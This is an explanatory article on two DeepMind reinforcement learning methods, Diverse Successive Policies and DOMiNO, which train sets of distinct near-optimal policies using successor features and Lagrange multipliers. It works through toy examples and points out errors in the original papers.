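# Finding diverse near-optimal policies with successor features and Lagrange multipliers

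## What problem do these methods solve?

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. Training normally produces a single *policy*, a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state, but many tasks have several very different good solutions. Two methods from DeepMind train a set of policies for the same task that behave as differently as possible while each earns nearly as much reward as the best one. *Discovering Diverse Nearly Optimal Policies with Successor Features* (Zahavy, O'Donoghue and colleagues, 2021) introduced Diverse Successive Policies, which trains the policies one after another. *Discovering Policies with DOMiNO* (Zahavy, Schroecker and colleagues, 2022) introduced a method that trains them all together.

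The walker is a simulated two-legged figure that moves in a vertical plane, and it belongs to a widely used set of benchmark control tasks. *DeepMind Control Suite* (Tassa, Doron and colleagues, 2018) defines its standing reward using only how upright the torso is and whether it reaches a minimal height, so the reward doesn't depend directly on the legs. The reward is between 0 and 1 per step and an episode lasts 1000 steps, so a walker that keeps its torso high and upright throughout scores close to 1000, whether it stands on one leg or two. Ordinary training returns one of these solutions, whereas Zahavy and colleagues used DOMiNO to obtain ten policies with high reward. Some stand on both legs, some stand on either leg with the other forward or back, and others spread the legs or stamp.

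Running ordinary training several times is a poor substitute for rewarding diversity. In 2021, Zahavy and colleagues trained a simulated dog to stand. It kept all four legs on the ground in every run without a diversity reward, but learned several ways to stand on three legs when given one. A simulated walker varied a little between runs without the reward, though much less than with it.

### States, visits and features

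Both methods start from a Markov decision process (MDP), the standard model of sequential decisions. An MDP has a set of states, a set of actions, a reward, and transition probabilities, which give the chance of each next state based only on the current state and action. For the walker, a state consists of the positions and velocities of its body parts, and an action sets six controls. The reward r(s, a) is the number received for taking action a in state s. The *task reward* rₑ comes from the environment. The subscript stands for "extrinsic", the usual term, as opposed to the "intrinsic" rewards that an algorithm computes itself.

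The *value* v of a policy is the reward it earns per step in the long run:

v = lim (T → ∞) (1/T) · E[r₁ + r₂ + … + r_T]

Here T is the number of steps and E is the average over randomness in the policy's choices and the environment. A common alternative is the discounted value, (1 − γ) · E[Σ γᵗ rₜ], where a factor γ between 0 and 1 shrinks later rewards. Zahavy and colleagues tried discounting in 2021 and found that it overemphasized the start of each trajectory, which left the policies less diverse over its whole length. They therefore averaged over runs of 1000 steps. They estimated that the early steps bias this average by about 5%, since their policies took only around 50 of those steps to settle into a steady pattern.

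The *occupancy measure* d records where a policy spends its time. Its entry d(s, a) is the long-run fraction of steps on which the policy is in state s and takes action a, so the entries are never negative and add up to one. With it, the value needs no limit. Multiply the reward of each state-action pair by the fraction of time the policy spends there, and add up:

v = Σ d(s, a) · r(s, a) = d · r

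The value is therefore linear in d. If one policy's occupancy measure lies halfway between those of two others, its value lies halfway between theirs. The occupancy measure also determines the policy in every state the policy visits, because dividing d(s, a) by the total for state s gives the probability of action a there. Two policies with different occupancy measures visit states or take actions with different frequencies, which is why Zahavy and colleagues chose the measure as the basis for diversity.

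A full table of visits is out of the question for a body with continuous joint angles. The practical substitute is a short list of *features*, φ(s, a), which are numbers that describe a state-action pair. In the Control Suite experiments the features are the positions and velocities of the body joints. The *successor features* ψ of a policy are the average of these numbers over the pairs it visits:

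ψ = Σ d(s, a) · φ(s, a)

*Quality-Diversity Actor-Critic* (Grillotti, Faldor and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a two-legged robot with two features, one per foot, each equal to 1 when that foot touches the ground and 0 otherwise. Successor features of (0.1, 0.6) then mean that the first foot is on the ground 10% of the time and the second 60%.

The term "successor features" comes from *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* (Barreto, Dabney and colleagues, 2016), which defines ψ as a discounted sum of features from a given starting state and action. Zahavy's group used the same name for the features' long-run average in 2021, then called that average "expected features" in 2022. With either definition, if the reward is a weighted sum of the features, r = φ · w, the weights move outside the sum or average, so the value is v = ψ · w (up to a factor of 1 − γ in the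 discounted case).

ψ and d are equal when the features are "one-hot", meaning that each state-action pair has its own feature, which is 1 at that pair and 0 everywhere else. The average of such a feature is the fraction of time the policy spends at its pair, which is the definition of d(s, a).

Using fewer features loses some information about behaviour. For example, a robot that steps from one foot to the other and a robot that hops on both feet at once can both have foot-contact averages of (0.5, 0.5), even though their gaits are clearly different. How well successor features summarise behaviour depends on the choice of features.

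### The constrained problem

The problem that both methods address is now short to write down:

maximise Diversity(π₁, …, πₙ)

subject to dᵢ · rₑ ≥ αv* for every i = 1, …, n

The set contains n policies, π₁ to πₙ, with n fixed in advance. Diversity is a function that takes the occupancy measures of the whole set, or in practice their successor features, and returns a number that is larger when the policies differ more. The problem statement leaves its exact form open, and the two papers contain several candidates. The occupancy measure of policy πᵢ is dᵢ, so dᵢ · rₑ is that policy's value on the task, and v* is the best value any policy can reach. The user chooses the *optimality ratio* α, between 0 and 1, and αv* is the *near-optimality threshold*. For a walker whose best score is 1000, an α of 0.9 requires every policy to score at least 900.

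The optimal value v* is unknown in advance, so both methods train a *reference policy* on the task reward alone and use its value as an estimate of v*. If that value is below v*, the threshold is too low by the same proportion.

This is a *constrained MDP*, an MDP in which the goal is to maximise one quantity while keeping another above or below a limit. Both methods solve it with Lagrange multipliers, adaptive weights that shift training towards the task when a policy's value drops below the threshold.

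The constraint applies to each policy separately, so an excellent policy cannot make up for a poor one. Extra task reward above the threshold makes no difference. If policies at 91% and 97% of the best value both meet the threshold, the more unusual one is the better choice. The user sets α to decide how much performance to give up for variety. Setting α to 1 admits only optimal policies, while setting it to 0 admits every policy, provided the task reward is never negative, so the search is for diversity alone.

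*Trajectory First* (Braun, Auddy and Toussaint, 2025) still uses this formulation unchanged for robot manipulation and credits it to the DOMiNO paper, but argues that the usual ways of solving it explore too little when the robot has to push or flip objects.

### An example with three actions

A very small MDP shows all of these quantities at once. It has one state and three actions, A, B and C, which pay 1.0, 0.9 and 0.5. After every action the state stays the same. A policy is then just three probabilities that add up to one, (p_A, p_B, p_C). Since there is only one state to be in, the occupancy measure is the same three numbers. With one-hot features the successor features are too, so ψ = d = (p_A, p_B, p_C), and the value is

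v = 1.0 · p_A + 0.9 · p_B + 0.5 · p_C

The best policy always takes A, which gives v* = 1.0. With α = 0.9 the threshold is 0.9.

The policy that always takes B has successor features (0, 1, 0) and a value of 0.9, which exactly meets the threshold. A second policy takes A or C with probability 0.5 each. Its successor features are (0.5, 0, 0.5) and its value is 0.5 · 1.0 + 0.5 · 0.5 = 0.75, which is below the threshold.

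It takes one more line to find every policy that passes. Replace p_A by 1 − p_B − p_C in the formula for v, require v ≥ 0.9, and the condition becomes

p_B + 5 · p_C ≤ 1

Taking C uses up the allowance five times as fast as taking B, because C's reward is 0.5 lower than A's, while B's is only 0.1 lower. A policy may take B on every step but C on at most a fifth of them. The set of all policies is a triangle with corners "always A", "always B" and "always C". Because the value is linear in d, the threshold cuts this triangle along a straight line and leaves a smaller one with corners (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0.8, 0, 0.2).

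The last of these corners is a policy that chooses its action at random. A policy that always takes the same action cannot take C and still meet the threshold, so some of the variety the threshold allows is available only to policies that mix actions. This is true of constrained MDPs in general, and it is one reason Zahavy and colleagues used policies that assign probabilities to actions.

"Always A" and "always B" are an attractive choice for a set of two policies because they never take the same action and both are good enough.

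### Why anyone would want the whole set

The most common motive is robustness. A policy that is best under the training conditions may fail when a motor breaks or the ground changes, while one that works differently may still succeed. Cully, Clune and colleagues (2014), in *Robots that can adapt like animals*, had already shown this on a real six-legged robot. They used simulation to build a store of about 13,000 gaits, which differed in how much of the time each leg touched the ground. The damaged robot tried gaits from the store, starting with those with the best predicted speed and revising the predictions after each trial. With one leg missing, it reached a median of 0.21 metres per second, compared with about 0.04 for a standard hand-designed gait. Across four kinds of damage, the search typically took about a minute and eight trials. This is good evidence for the general idea, but it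 does not settle whether ten policies can do what 13,000 gaits did, which the DOMiNO paper tests separately.

A second motive is transfer to new tasks, where successor features are directly useful. Suppose the rewards in the three-action example change to 0.3 for A, 0.8 for B and 0.5 for C. The new values of the stored policies follow from ψ · w without further training, and are 0.3 for "always A" and 0.8 for "always B". Keeping only the original optimum would give 0.3. Barreto and colleagues proved a stronger result about the policy that, in each state, takes the action with the highest value under any stored policy. This policy does at least as well as every stored policy, apart from a loss of at most 2ε/(1 − γ) if the value estimates are off by up to ε. However, the calculation assumes that only the reward has changed. Successor features depend on how the environment responds to actions,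 so after a leg breaks the old ψ is out of date, and the only way to find out which policy still works is to try them. Successor features therefore help much more with transfer than with robustness, although the two are often given together as reasons for diversity.

Zahavy and colleagues closed their 2021 paper with a motive from engineering practice. An engineer training a robot to walk does not know in advance which reward will produce the desired gait, so the usual routine is to train with a first guess, look at the result, adjust the reward and train again. A method that returns several gaits per attempt would give the engineer a choice each time. They offered this as a future application, so the case for it rests on argument. It seems reasonable to me only in that the walker's reward plainly doesn't specify how the legs should move. Whether the wanted gait is among the ten depends on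 luck and on the features.

Evolutionary *quality-diversity* search has the same aim. *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites* (Mouret and Clune, 2015) describes its best-known form, MAP-Elites. The user divides a space of features into cells, and the algorithm randomly changes stored solutions and keeps an archive of the best one found for each cell. Diverse Successive Policies and DOMiNO replace the random changes with reward maximisation, and the archive with a small set of policies that must all pass the threshold. Suppose that in the three-action example an archive has one cell per action and stores only policies that always take the same action. It would keep "always C" because that is the only candidate for its cell, whereas the constraint at α = 0.9 rules that policy out.

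## How is the difference between policies measured and turned into a reward?

Both DeepMind methods base the diversity function on differences between the policies' successor features, which are averages. A reinforcement learning algorithm learns from a number it receives at every step, so it can't maximise a difference between averages directly. Both methods therefore give it a diversity reward at each step.

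### Why a distance is not an ordinary reward

An ordinary reward gives each state-action pair a fixed number, so a policy's value is linear in its occupancy measure, but a squared distance isn't. In the three-action example with one-hot features, "always A" has successor features (1, 0, 0), and "always B" and "always C" are both at a squared distance of 2 from it. A policy that takes B and C half the time each has successor features (0, 0.5, 0.5), so its squared distance is 1 + 0.25 + 0.25 = 1.5. If the squared distance were the value of some ordinary reward, it would be 2 for this policy, the average of the values for "always B" and "always C".

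A function is *convex* if its value at a mixture of points is never greater than the same mixture of its values at those points, as is the case here. *Reward is Enough for Convex MDPs* (Zahavy et al., 2021) proved that for some convex functions, no fixed reward has the same best policies. Its example is the goal of spreading visits as evenly as possible. In the three-action MDP, the only policy that achieves this takes each action a third of the time. But for every fixed reward, at least one policy that always takes the same action is optimal.

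The way out is that a smooth function is nearly linear over a small change. Write F for the diversity of the set, d for a policy's current occupancy measure and d′ for a slightly different one. Then

F(d′) ≈ F(d) + Σ (d′(s, a) − d(s, a)) · ∂F/∂d(s, a)

The derivative ∂F/∂d(s, a) is one number per state-action pair, as a reward is. Only the term Σ d′(s, a) · ∂F/∂d(s, a) in the formula depends on the new policy, and it equals that policy's value when the derivative is used as the reward. Increasing diversity a little is therefore an ordinary reinforcement learning problem that any standard method can work on. Once the policies have changed, the approximation is out of date, so the algorithm computes a new reward.

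A reward that changes during training can make the policies swing back and forth. To dampen this, the theory evaluates the gradient at the average of all the occupancy measures so far. DOMiNO approximates this with a running average of each policy's features that keeps 99% of the old average at each update. The theory's convergence guarantee is for minimising a convex function, so it doesn't apply to these methods, which maximise one.

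### The reward for two policies

With only two policies, a natural measure of diversity is half the squared distance between their successor features:

F = ½ ‖ψ₁ − ψ₂‖²

Since ψ₁ = Σ d₁(s, a) · φ(s, a), a small increase in d₁(s, a) moves ψ₁ by that amount times φ(s, a). The derivative of F with respect to ψ₁ is ψ₁ − ψ₂, because the ½ cancels the 2 from the square. By the chain rule, the reward for the first policy is

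r₁(s, a) = φ(s, a) · (ψ₁ − ψ₂)

The second policy's reward is the same expression with the sign reversed. Each policy earns reward for features it already shows more than the other does, so the reward amplifies any existing difference.

Suppose that in the three-action example policy 1 takes A 60% of the time and B 40%, while policy 2 takes A 80% and B 20%. The difference ψ₁ − ψ₂ is (−0.2, 0.2, 0). Policy 1 receives −0.2 for A, 0.2 for B and nothing for C, so it shifts towards B until it always takes B. Policy 2 receives the opposite rewards and shifts towards A until it always takes A. Without the threshold, always taking C would be equally far from always taking A, but neither policy took C to begin with, so the reward had no difference in C to amplify.

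Pieter Abbeel and Andrew Ng derived this reward with the opposite sign in 2004 for apprenticeship learning, in which a program learns to behave like an expert. Their reward, φ · (ψ_expert − ψ), moves the learner's average features towards the expert's.

If the two policies are identical, ψ₁ − ψ₂ is zero, so the reward is zero in every state. The squared distance is then at its minimum, and its gradient is zero, so it gives no direction for increasing the distance. The same happens when policies behave differently but have the same average features, like the stepping and hopping robots.

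DOMiNO starts in this position because Zahavy and colleagues give every policy the same initial feature averages, so the first differences have to come from elsewhere. All the policies share one neural network that takes the policy's number as an input. The network's random initial weights can make the policies behave slightly differently, and random action choices add further variation. The diversity reward then enlarges these differences, so chance early in training can influence which behaviours the set ends up with.

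### More than two policies

DOMiNO's *repulsive objective* measures each policy's distance to its nearest neighbour in the set:

maximise ½ Σᵢ min_{j≠i} ‖ψᵢ − ψⱼ‖²

Zahavy and colleagues call the distance from a policy to the rest of the set the "Hausdorff distance", but their formula gives the smallest distance between any point of one set and any point of the other. The usual Hausdorff distance is the largest distance from any point in either set to its nearest point in the other. For the sets {0, 10} and {0}, the smallest distance is 0 but the Hausdorff distance is 10. The wrong name doesn't affect the method, which needs the distance from one policy to its nearest neighbour. However, the diversity scores in the paper's graphs are also nearest-neighbour distances, not Hausdorff distances in the usual sense.

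Writing j* for the nearest neighbour of policy i, the reward is

rᵢ(s, a) = φ(s, a) · (ψᵢ − ψ_{j*})

If two neighbours are equally near, the gradient is undefined, and the algorithm can use either of them.

This reward is only part of the objective's gradient. Policy i may also be the nearest neighbour of other policies, so moving it can change their terms of the sum, but DOMiNO's reward leaves out those terms. For example, three policies described by one feature between 0 and 1 might have averages of 0, 0.3 and 1. The middle policy's nearest neighbour is at 0, so DOMiNO's reward pushes it upwards until it reaches 0.5, where its two neighbours are equally far away. The full gradient for the middle policy is 0.3 + 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.1, which pushes it towards 0 because that widens the gap to the policy at 1.

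The problem comes from the objective itself, which equals 0.375 when the policies are evenly spaced at 0, 0.5 and 1, but 0.5 when two are identical at 0 and the third is at 1. DOMiNO leaves out the other policies' terms and trains each policy to improve its own gap, which leads to even spacing. Policies have more room to spread out when there are many features, so the conflict may rarely be this sharp. Still, a set of policies with a high total score can contain a duplicate. For several tasks, the DOMiNO paper also shows the distance between every pair of its ten policies, which would reveal any duplicates.

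### Setting a target distance

The repulsive reward never switches off. Two policies that are already very different still push each other apart, and the push grows with the distance. DOMiNO's second objective stops at a target distance ℓ₀. Zahavy and colleagues named it after the Van der Waals force, which repels atoms that are very close and attracts those farther apart. With ℓᵢ for the distance from policy i to its nearest neighbour, the *Van der Waals objective* is

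maximise Σᵢ (0.5 ℓᵢ² − 0.2 ℓᵢ⁵/ℓ₀³)

The derivative of one term with respect to ℓᵢ is ℓᵢ − ℓᵢ⁴/ℓ₀³, or ℓᵢ(1 − (ℓᵢ/ℓ₀)³). The derivative of the distance ℓᵢ with respect to dᵢ(s, a) is φ(s, a) · (ψᵢ − ψ_{j*})/ℓᵢ. Multiplying the two cancels ℓᵢ and leaves

rᵢ(s, a) = (1 − (ℓᵢ/ℓ₀)³) · φ(s, a) · (ψᵢ − ψ_{j*})

This is the repulsive reward multiplied by a bracket that depends on the current distance. At half the target distance, the bracket is 1 − 0.125 = 0.875, so the repulsion is almost as strong as it would be without the bracket. At ℓ₀ it is 0, which leaves only the task reward. At 1.5 times the target it is 1 − 3.375 = −2.375, so repulsion becomes attraction. After also multiplying by the distance between the policies, the pull at 1.5ℓ₀ is about eight times as strong as the push at 0.5ℓ₀.

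Identical policies still receive zero reward, because the bracket multiplies their difference, which is zero. The attraction acts only between a policy and its nearest neighbour, so ten policies could form a chain with gaps of ℓ₀ between neighbours and its ends 9ℓ₀ apart. ℓ₀ therefore sets the spacing between neighbours without limiting the spread of the whole set. Kolev, Vlastelica and Martius (2025) point out in *Dual-Force* that the repulsive objective is the limit as ℓ₀ goes to infinity, where the bracket is always 1.

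Zahavy and colleagues chose the powers in the formula to give a simple reward. The bracket is a special case of (ℓ/ℓ₀)^p − (ℓ/ℓ₀)^q, with a repulsive power p = 0 and an attractive power q = 3, where p must be less than q. They also tried other combinations of p = 0, 1 and 2 with q = 3, 4 and 5, and found no significant effect on final reward or diversity.

Three of the nine runs became diverse more slowly but eventually reached the same level. The paper attributes them to an "attractive" power of 2, but it must mean the repulsive power, since only that one took the value 2. The formula suggests why these runs were slower. At a tenth of the target distance, a repulsive power of 2 multiplies the push by 0.01, while a power of 0 leaves it at full strength. With a power of 2, policies that start out nearly identical are therefore pushed apart only weakly at first.

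### The rewards of 2021

Diverse Successive Policies avoids a moving target by training one policy at a time. The earlier policies are finished, so their successor features stay fixed while the new one learns. Zahavy and colleagues proposed two rewards for this setting, both of which penalise overlap with the earlier policies' successor features:

average: r(s) = −φ(s) · (ψ₁ + … + ψₖ)/k

minimum: r(s) = min over j of (−φ(s) · ψⱼ)

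The "average" reward compares the current features with the mean features of the k earlier policies. The "minimum" reward penalises overlap with whichever earlier policy overlaps most in each state. The two rewards differ when the earlier policies' features cancel out. Suppose the only feature is forward velocity, φ, and the two earlier policies average +1 and −1. Their mean is 0, so the "average" reward is 0 whatever the new policy does. The "minimum" reward is the smaller of −φ and φ, which is highest at zero velocity, so it encourages the new policy to stand still.

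In the three-action example with α = 0.9, the method finds the three corners of the permitted triangle in turn. The first policy is "always A". Both rewards are then −1 for A and 0 for B and C, and the policy that avoids A most while meeting the threshold is "always B". For the third policy, both rewards penalise A and B equally and are 0 for C, so the best policy takes C as often as the threshold allows, which gives (0.8, 0, 0.2).

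A fourth policy would repeat one of the first three. The "average" reward would give "always B" again and the "minimum" reward would give (0.8, 0, 0.2) again, because at least one corner of the triangle is optimal for any fixed reward. If the first three policies stayed fixed, DOMiNO's repulsive reward would push a fourth to a roughly equal mixture of A and B, well away from all three. A simulated walker has far more corners than this toy problem, so repetition is less of a risk with a set of eight policies.

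### Two older ideas

Zahavy and colleagues also used successor features to examine two existing ways of producing diverse policies.

One method is to reward policies for being easy to tell apart. Benjamin Eysenbach and colleagues introduced DIAYN ("Diversity Is All You Need"), in which a classifier predicts which policy z reached a given state s. The policy's reward is log p(z|s) − log p(z), where p(z|s) is the probability the classifier assigns to the correct policy and p(z) is the prior probability of picking that policy. A policy therefore gets a higher reward in states that the others rarely visit.

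The 2021 paper proves that the resulting objective is convex in the policy's occupancy measure. Minimising a convex function leads to its lowest value from any starting point, but maximising one can lead to any of several local maxima, and training may stop at a low one. The reward can also reach its maximum when two policies look almost the same. If one standing walker always leans forward by one or two degrees and another by three or four, a classifier that sees the angle can tell them apart every time.

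This objection has limits, some of which the paper acknowledges. Random starting points and noisy updates may help training escape a poor local optimum, and the local optima may all be nearly as good as the best one, as seems to happen when training deep neural networks. The objection also applies to DOMiNO, the successor to the 2021 method, because DOMiNO maximises a squared distance, which is also convex and can have poor local optima. The stronger reason to prefer distance is that it keeps rewarding larger differences after the policies have become distinguishable.

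In *Learning Diverse Skills for Local Navigation under Multi-constraint Optimality*, Cheng, Vlastelica and colleagues (2023) make the related complaint that objectives like DIAYN's push each policy away from the average of the set without ensuring that every pair differs. A duplicate can lower the objective only slightly. For example, if eight out of ten policies are perfectly recognisable and the other two are identical to each other, the objective still reaches about 94% of its maximum.

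The classifier also has to learn while the policies change. Kolev and colleagues argue that this becomes a serious problem when a program learns only from recorded data, because estimates of what the updated policy does are less accurate and the reward keeps shifting. As a result, the classifier often fails to separate the policies. The successor-feature rewards need only averages, which can be estimated from the recordings by giving more weight to steps the new policy would take more often.

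The other idea is to prepare for the worst possible reward. An adversary sees the set of policies and chooses weights w, with length at most 1, for a reward φ · w. The agent then uses whichever policy in the set has the highest value ψ · w. A varied set should do well because it contains good policies for more rewards.

The flaw is that one policy can do as well as any set. Against a single policy, the adversary chooses w to point directly away from ψ, which makes the value −‖ψ‖. The best single policy therefore has the shortest successor-feature vector, and von Neumann's minimax theorem shows that even the set of all policies cannot achieve a higher worst-case value. In the three-action example without a threshold, this policy takes each action a third of the time and has a worst-case value of −0.577. The set of "always A", "always B" and "always C" has the same worst-case value.

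The argument holds only if policies can choose actions at random. If every policy must always take the same action in a given state, a single policy in the example gets −1 in the worst case and the set of three gets −0.577, so variety helps. But Diverse Successive Policies uses random policies, so the flaw remains. Zahavy and colleagues also proved that an earlier procedure for this game, which repeatedly adds the best policy against the current worst reward, converges quickly to the solution. Fast convergence is a drawback for anyone who wants many policies, because adding more policies after that brings no improvement.

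### The comparison by eye

Zahavy and colleagues tested four diversity rewards and a version with no diversity reward in the DeepMind Control Suite. Each run produced eight policies, with α = 0.9 and a million steps of experience per policy.

For a standing walker, they judged the "minimum" reward best. The "average" reward also produced different ways of standing, but they were less varied. The worst-case reward added nothing new after the third iteration, as the theory suggests. Rewarding discriminability produced some variety, though less than the two new rewards. Their explanation is that policies trained only for the task are already easy to tell apart, so training fails to escape a local optimum.

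In the walker's walking task, the two new rewards again produced much more variety than the older ones. With the "average" reward, the walker learned to walk with one leg lifted, with high knees or on its heels. All but one of the policies in the two walker tasks met the 90% threshold. For the simulated dog, the paper compares only the "minimum" reward with no diversity reward, so these results can't be used to tell which diversity reward is better. In simpler tasks, such as balancing a pole on a cart, the policies mostly mirrored each other, with one moving clockwise and the next anticlockwise.

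All these judgements come from watching videos. The paper explains that researchers in quality-diversity search haven't agreed on a single measure of diversity and that some argue there shouldn't be one. Using videos has an advantage, because a score based on successor features would favour the rewards that use them most directly. But the people judging the videos had designed two of the four rewards, and the paper reports no blind rating. They also didn't repeat the runs with different random seeds, arguing that the paper's only numerical claim was that the policies met the threshold. The comparison is good evidence that the new rewards can produce visibly different gaits, but it only weakly supports the ranking.

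The DOMiNO paper adds a numerical score and repeated runs. The score is the nearest-neighbour distance that the repulsive reward is designed to increase, so it measures whether training achieved its aim but not whether a person would find the results more varied. The paper does not explicitly compare its method with earlier ones, and it is unclear how much the change from the 2021 rewards to nearest-neighbour distances increased diversity.

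### Which features should count?

A small change in the features can determine whether these rewards distinguish two policies. If the only feature is forward velocity, a walker that stands still and one that rocks back and forth both average zero, but replacing velocity with speed, which ignores direction, separates them. Scale also matters, because doubling a feature's values quadruples its contribution to the squared distance. Changing the units of joint velocities can therefore change which behaviours the algorithm finds.

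Joint positions and velocities are a reasonable choice for a walker, since they describe how the body moves. They aren't available when the input is a camera image, and Zahavy and colleagues warn that raw pixels may not lead to meaningful diversity. As a first step they tried a learned *embedding*, the list of numbers that the lower layers of the agent's own network compute from the observations. They trained sets of policies on the standing task with each kind of feature and measured the diversity of both in both spaces, averaging over 20 seeds:

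| | Trained for diversity in observations | Trained for diversity in the embedding |
|---|---|---|
| Measured in observations | 1.21 ± 0.05 | 1.01 ± 0.05 |
| Measured in the embedding | 2.14 ± 0.09 | 2.35 ± 0.09 |

Scores are comparable only within a row, because the two spaces have different scales. Policies score highest in the space they were trained on. Those trained on the embedding reach 83% of the best score in observation space, and those trained on observations reach 91% of the best score in the embedding space.

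Diversity in one space therefore corresponds fairly well to diversity in the other. However, the table has no column for policies trained without a diversity reward, so it doesn't show how much of the 1.01 is due to the embedding. The test also used a task whose raw observations already work well as features, so it provides little evidence about images, where a learned embedding would matter most. The paper leaves higher-dimensional tasks and how to train good embeddings to future work.

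Later researchers still choose features partly by hand. Cheng and colleagues write that the features can in principle be anything, but that choosing them carefully, using human or learned expertise, can improve the outcome.

Research on using successor features for new tasks has made more progress on choosing the features. There, a program first learns without a reward. When it receives one, it must act well immediately by approximating the reward as a weighted sum of features. Ollivier (2025), in *Which Features are Best for Successor Features?*, derived the features with the best expected performance and found that they are the same for three families of tasks: reaching a random goal, collecting random rewards present everywhere, and collecting a few rewards scattered at random.

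The best features capture long-range patterns in the reward when the environment is deterministic and later rewards count almost as much as immediate ones, and short-range patterns when only immediate rewards matter. The result is approximate and applies to policies that stay close to a reference policy. Ollivier gives no algorithm for learning the features.

In *Successor Clusters*, Bagot et al. (2025) group states by the minimum expected number of steps between them. The successor features then predict how much time a policy spends in each group. The paper proves that such features can approximate any reward that doesn't change too abruptly between nearby states, and reports that the method does better on new tasks than earlier successor-feature methods in several continuous control benchmarks.

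Both papers judge features by the reward a program earns on new tasks, but features that are good for this may be poor for diversity. Long-range features could separate walkers that go to different places yet miss the difference between two gaits, which lies in movements that repeat every second or so. If each group of states has its own 0-or-1 feature, two policies that stay in neighbouring groups are just as far apart as two that stay at opposite ends of the environment, even though time spent in each group is a coarse version of the occupancy measure and so seems a natural basis for diversity. Neither paper tests its features with a diversity reward, so there is still no established criterion for choosing them.

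## How does the Lagrange multiplier balance task reward against diversity?

With the diversity reward alone, a walker might earn as much by lying on the ground as by finding a new way to stand. The threshold αv* should rule that out, but a standard reinforcement learning algorithm only maximises a reward and can't enforce a constraint. Both DeepMind methods therefore build the constraint into the reward by giving each policy its own *Lagrange multiplier* μ, a number that sets the weight of the task reward and changes throughout training.

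### From a constraint to a reward

Let F be the diversity of the set. The *Lagrangian* combines it with every policy's constraint:

L = F(d₁, …, dₙ) + Σᵢ μᵢ · (dᵢ · rₑ − αv*), where every μᵢ ≥ 0

The bracket is the policy's margin over the threshold, which is positive when the policy passes and negative when it fails. Training adjusts the policies to increase L and the multipliers to decrease it. While a policy fails, raising its multiplier lowers L without limit, so no amount of diversity can make up for a lasting failure. When a policy exceeds the threshold, L is lowest at μᵢ = 0, where only diversity counts.

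Suppose for now that μ stays fixed. The derivative of F with respect to a policy's occupancy measure is its diversity reward, r_d. The derivative of d · rₑ is the task reward, and the threshold drops out because it doesn't depend on what the policy does. The policy therefore trains on

r(s, a) = r_d(s, a) + μ · rₑ(s, a)

Any standard algorithm can maximise this reward. The derivative of L with respect to μ is the margin, and a small step against it gives the rule for the multiplier:

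μ ← max(0, μ − η · (v − αv*))

Here v is the policy's value and η is a small step size. The multiplier rises when v is below the threshold and falls when it is above. *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the usual procedure for such problems, which alternates between updating the policy and updating the multiplier.

In the three-action example, the search for a third policy shows how the rule adjusts μ. The earlier policies are "always A" and "always B", so the "average" diversity reward is −0.5 for A and B and 0 for C. Adding μ times the task rewards gives μ − 0.5 for A, 0.9μ − 0.5 for B and 0.5μ for C. If μ is below 1, C has the highest total reward. "Always C" has a value of 0.5, which is 0.4 below the threshold, so μ rises. If μ is above 1, A has the highest total reward. "Always A" is 0.1 above the threshold, so μ falls.

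At μ = 1, A and C give the same reward. If the policy switched completely between them, each update with C would raise μ four times as much as an update with A would lower it. For μ to stay near 1, the policy would have to take A four fifths of the time. Its average behaviour would then be (0.8, 0, 0.2), the third corner of the permitted triangle.

### Conflicting signs in the papers

The 2021 paper gets one sign in its Lagrangian wrong. Zahavy and colleagues use the mirror image of the formula above, in which the policy minimises and the multiplier maximises:

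L = −d · (r_d + λrₑ) − λαv*

The paper's λ is the μ used here, and the last term should be +λαv*. As printed, the derivative with respect to λ is −(v + αv*), which is negative for any positive values, so the multiplier would fall to zero even for a policy far below the threshold.

The explanation that follows is right that the multiplier decreases when a policy meets the constraint, but it wrongly adds that this puts more emphasis on the extrinsic reward, when it puts less. The paper's loss function for training the multiplier has the right signs, so both mistakes probably affect only the explanation.

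The DOMiNO paper also starts by minimising a function, which it calls "the diversity objective". This works only if the function is the negative of diversity. The paper's final reward, r_d + μrₑ, is correct.

Some later papers put the multiplier on diversity instead. Grillotti and colleagues restate DOMiNO this way for comparison, giving the reference policy a multiplier of 0 and lowering any other policy's multiplier when that policy is below the threshold. The behaviour is the same, but a high multiplier now gives more weight to diversity rather than task reward. Braun and colleagues keep DOMiNO's convention of putting the multiplier on the task reward.

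### Keeping the reward bounded

The basic rule sets no upper limit on μ, so a policy's multiplier grows at every update while the policy stays below the threshold. If μ reaches 100, the task part of the reward is a hundred times larger than at μ = 1, and so are the totals that the network has to predict. These large changes in scale make training unstable.

Both methods avoid this by passing μ through the sigmoid function, σ(μ) = 1/(1 + e^(−μ)), which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The reward becomes

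r = σ(μ) · rₑ + (1 − σ(μ)) · r_d

The two weights add up to one, so the combined reward always lies between the task reward and the diversity reward. The multiplier μ can now be negative, and μ = 0 weights the two rewards equally.

This is the reward from the Lagrangian multiplied by a positive constant, so the best policy is the same. Dividing it by 1 − σ(μ) gives r_d + e^μ · rₑ, so the original multiplier is e^μ. In the three-action example, the balance point of 1 corresponds to μ = 0.

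The loss for the multiplier, which training tries to reduce, is

σ(μ) · (v − αv*)

Its slope is σ(μ) · (1 − σ(μ)) · (v − αv*). The product of the first two factors is 0.25 at μ = 0 but only 0.0066 at μ = ±5. At those extremes, plain gradient descent barely changes the multiplier, even after the policy has crossed the threshold.

In the 2021 method this is a particular risk at the start of each policy's training. The new policy begins with a fresh network but has to match 90% of a finished reference policy, so it fails the constraint for many updates. Zahavy and colleagues added an entropy term to the loss:

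σ(μ) · (v − αv*) − 0.01 · H(σ(μ))

The entropy H is largest when σ(μ) = 0.5, so the term pulls the weights towards an even split. The new slope is σ(μ) · (1 − σ(μ)) · (v − αv* + 0.01μ), which is zero when μ = −100 · (v − αv*). For a policy stuck 0.05 below the threshold, μ settles at 5 instead of growing indefinitely. For one stuck 0.4 below, μ settles at 40, where the task weight is practically 1, so the term gives little protection when the shortfall is large.

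The entropy term also shifts the constraint slightly. If a policy needs a task weight of 0.88 to maintain its performance, μ has to be about 2, and it stays there only if the policy is 0.02 below the threshold. With a best value of 1, that policy would settle at a value of 0.88 instead of 0.9. The paper doesn't discuss this effect. DOMiNO's loss for the multiplier has no entropy term. It probably needs one less because the reference policy also starts untrained, so the threshold starts low and rises as that policy improves.

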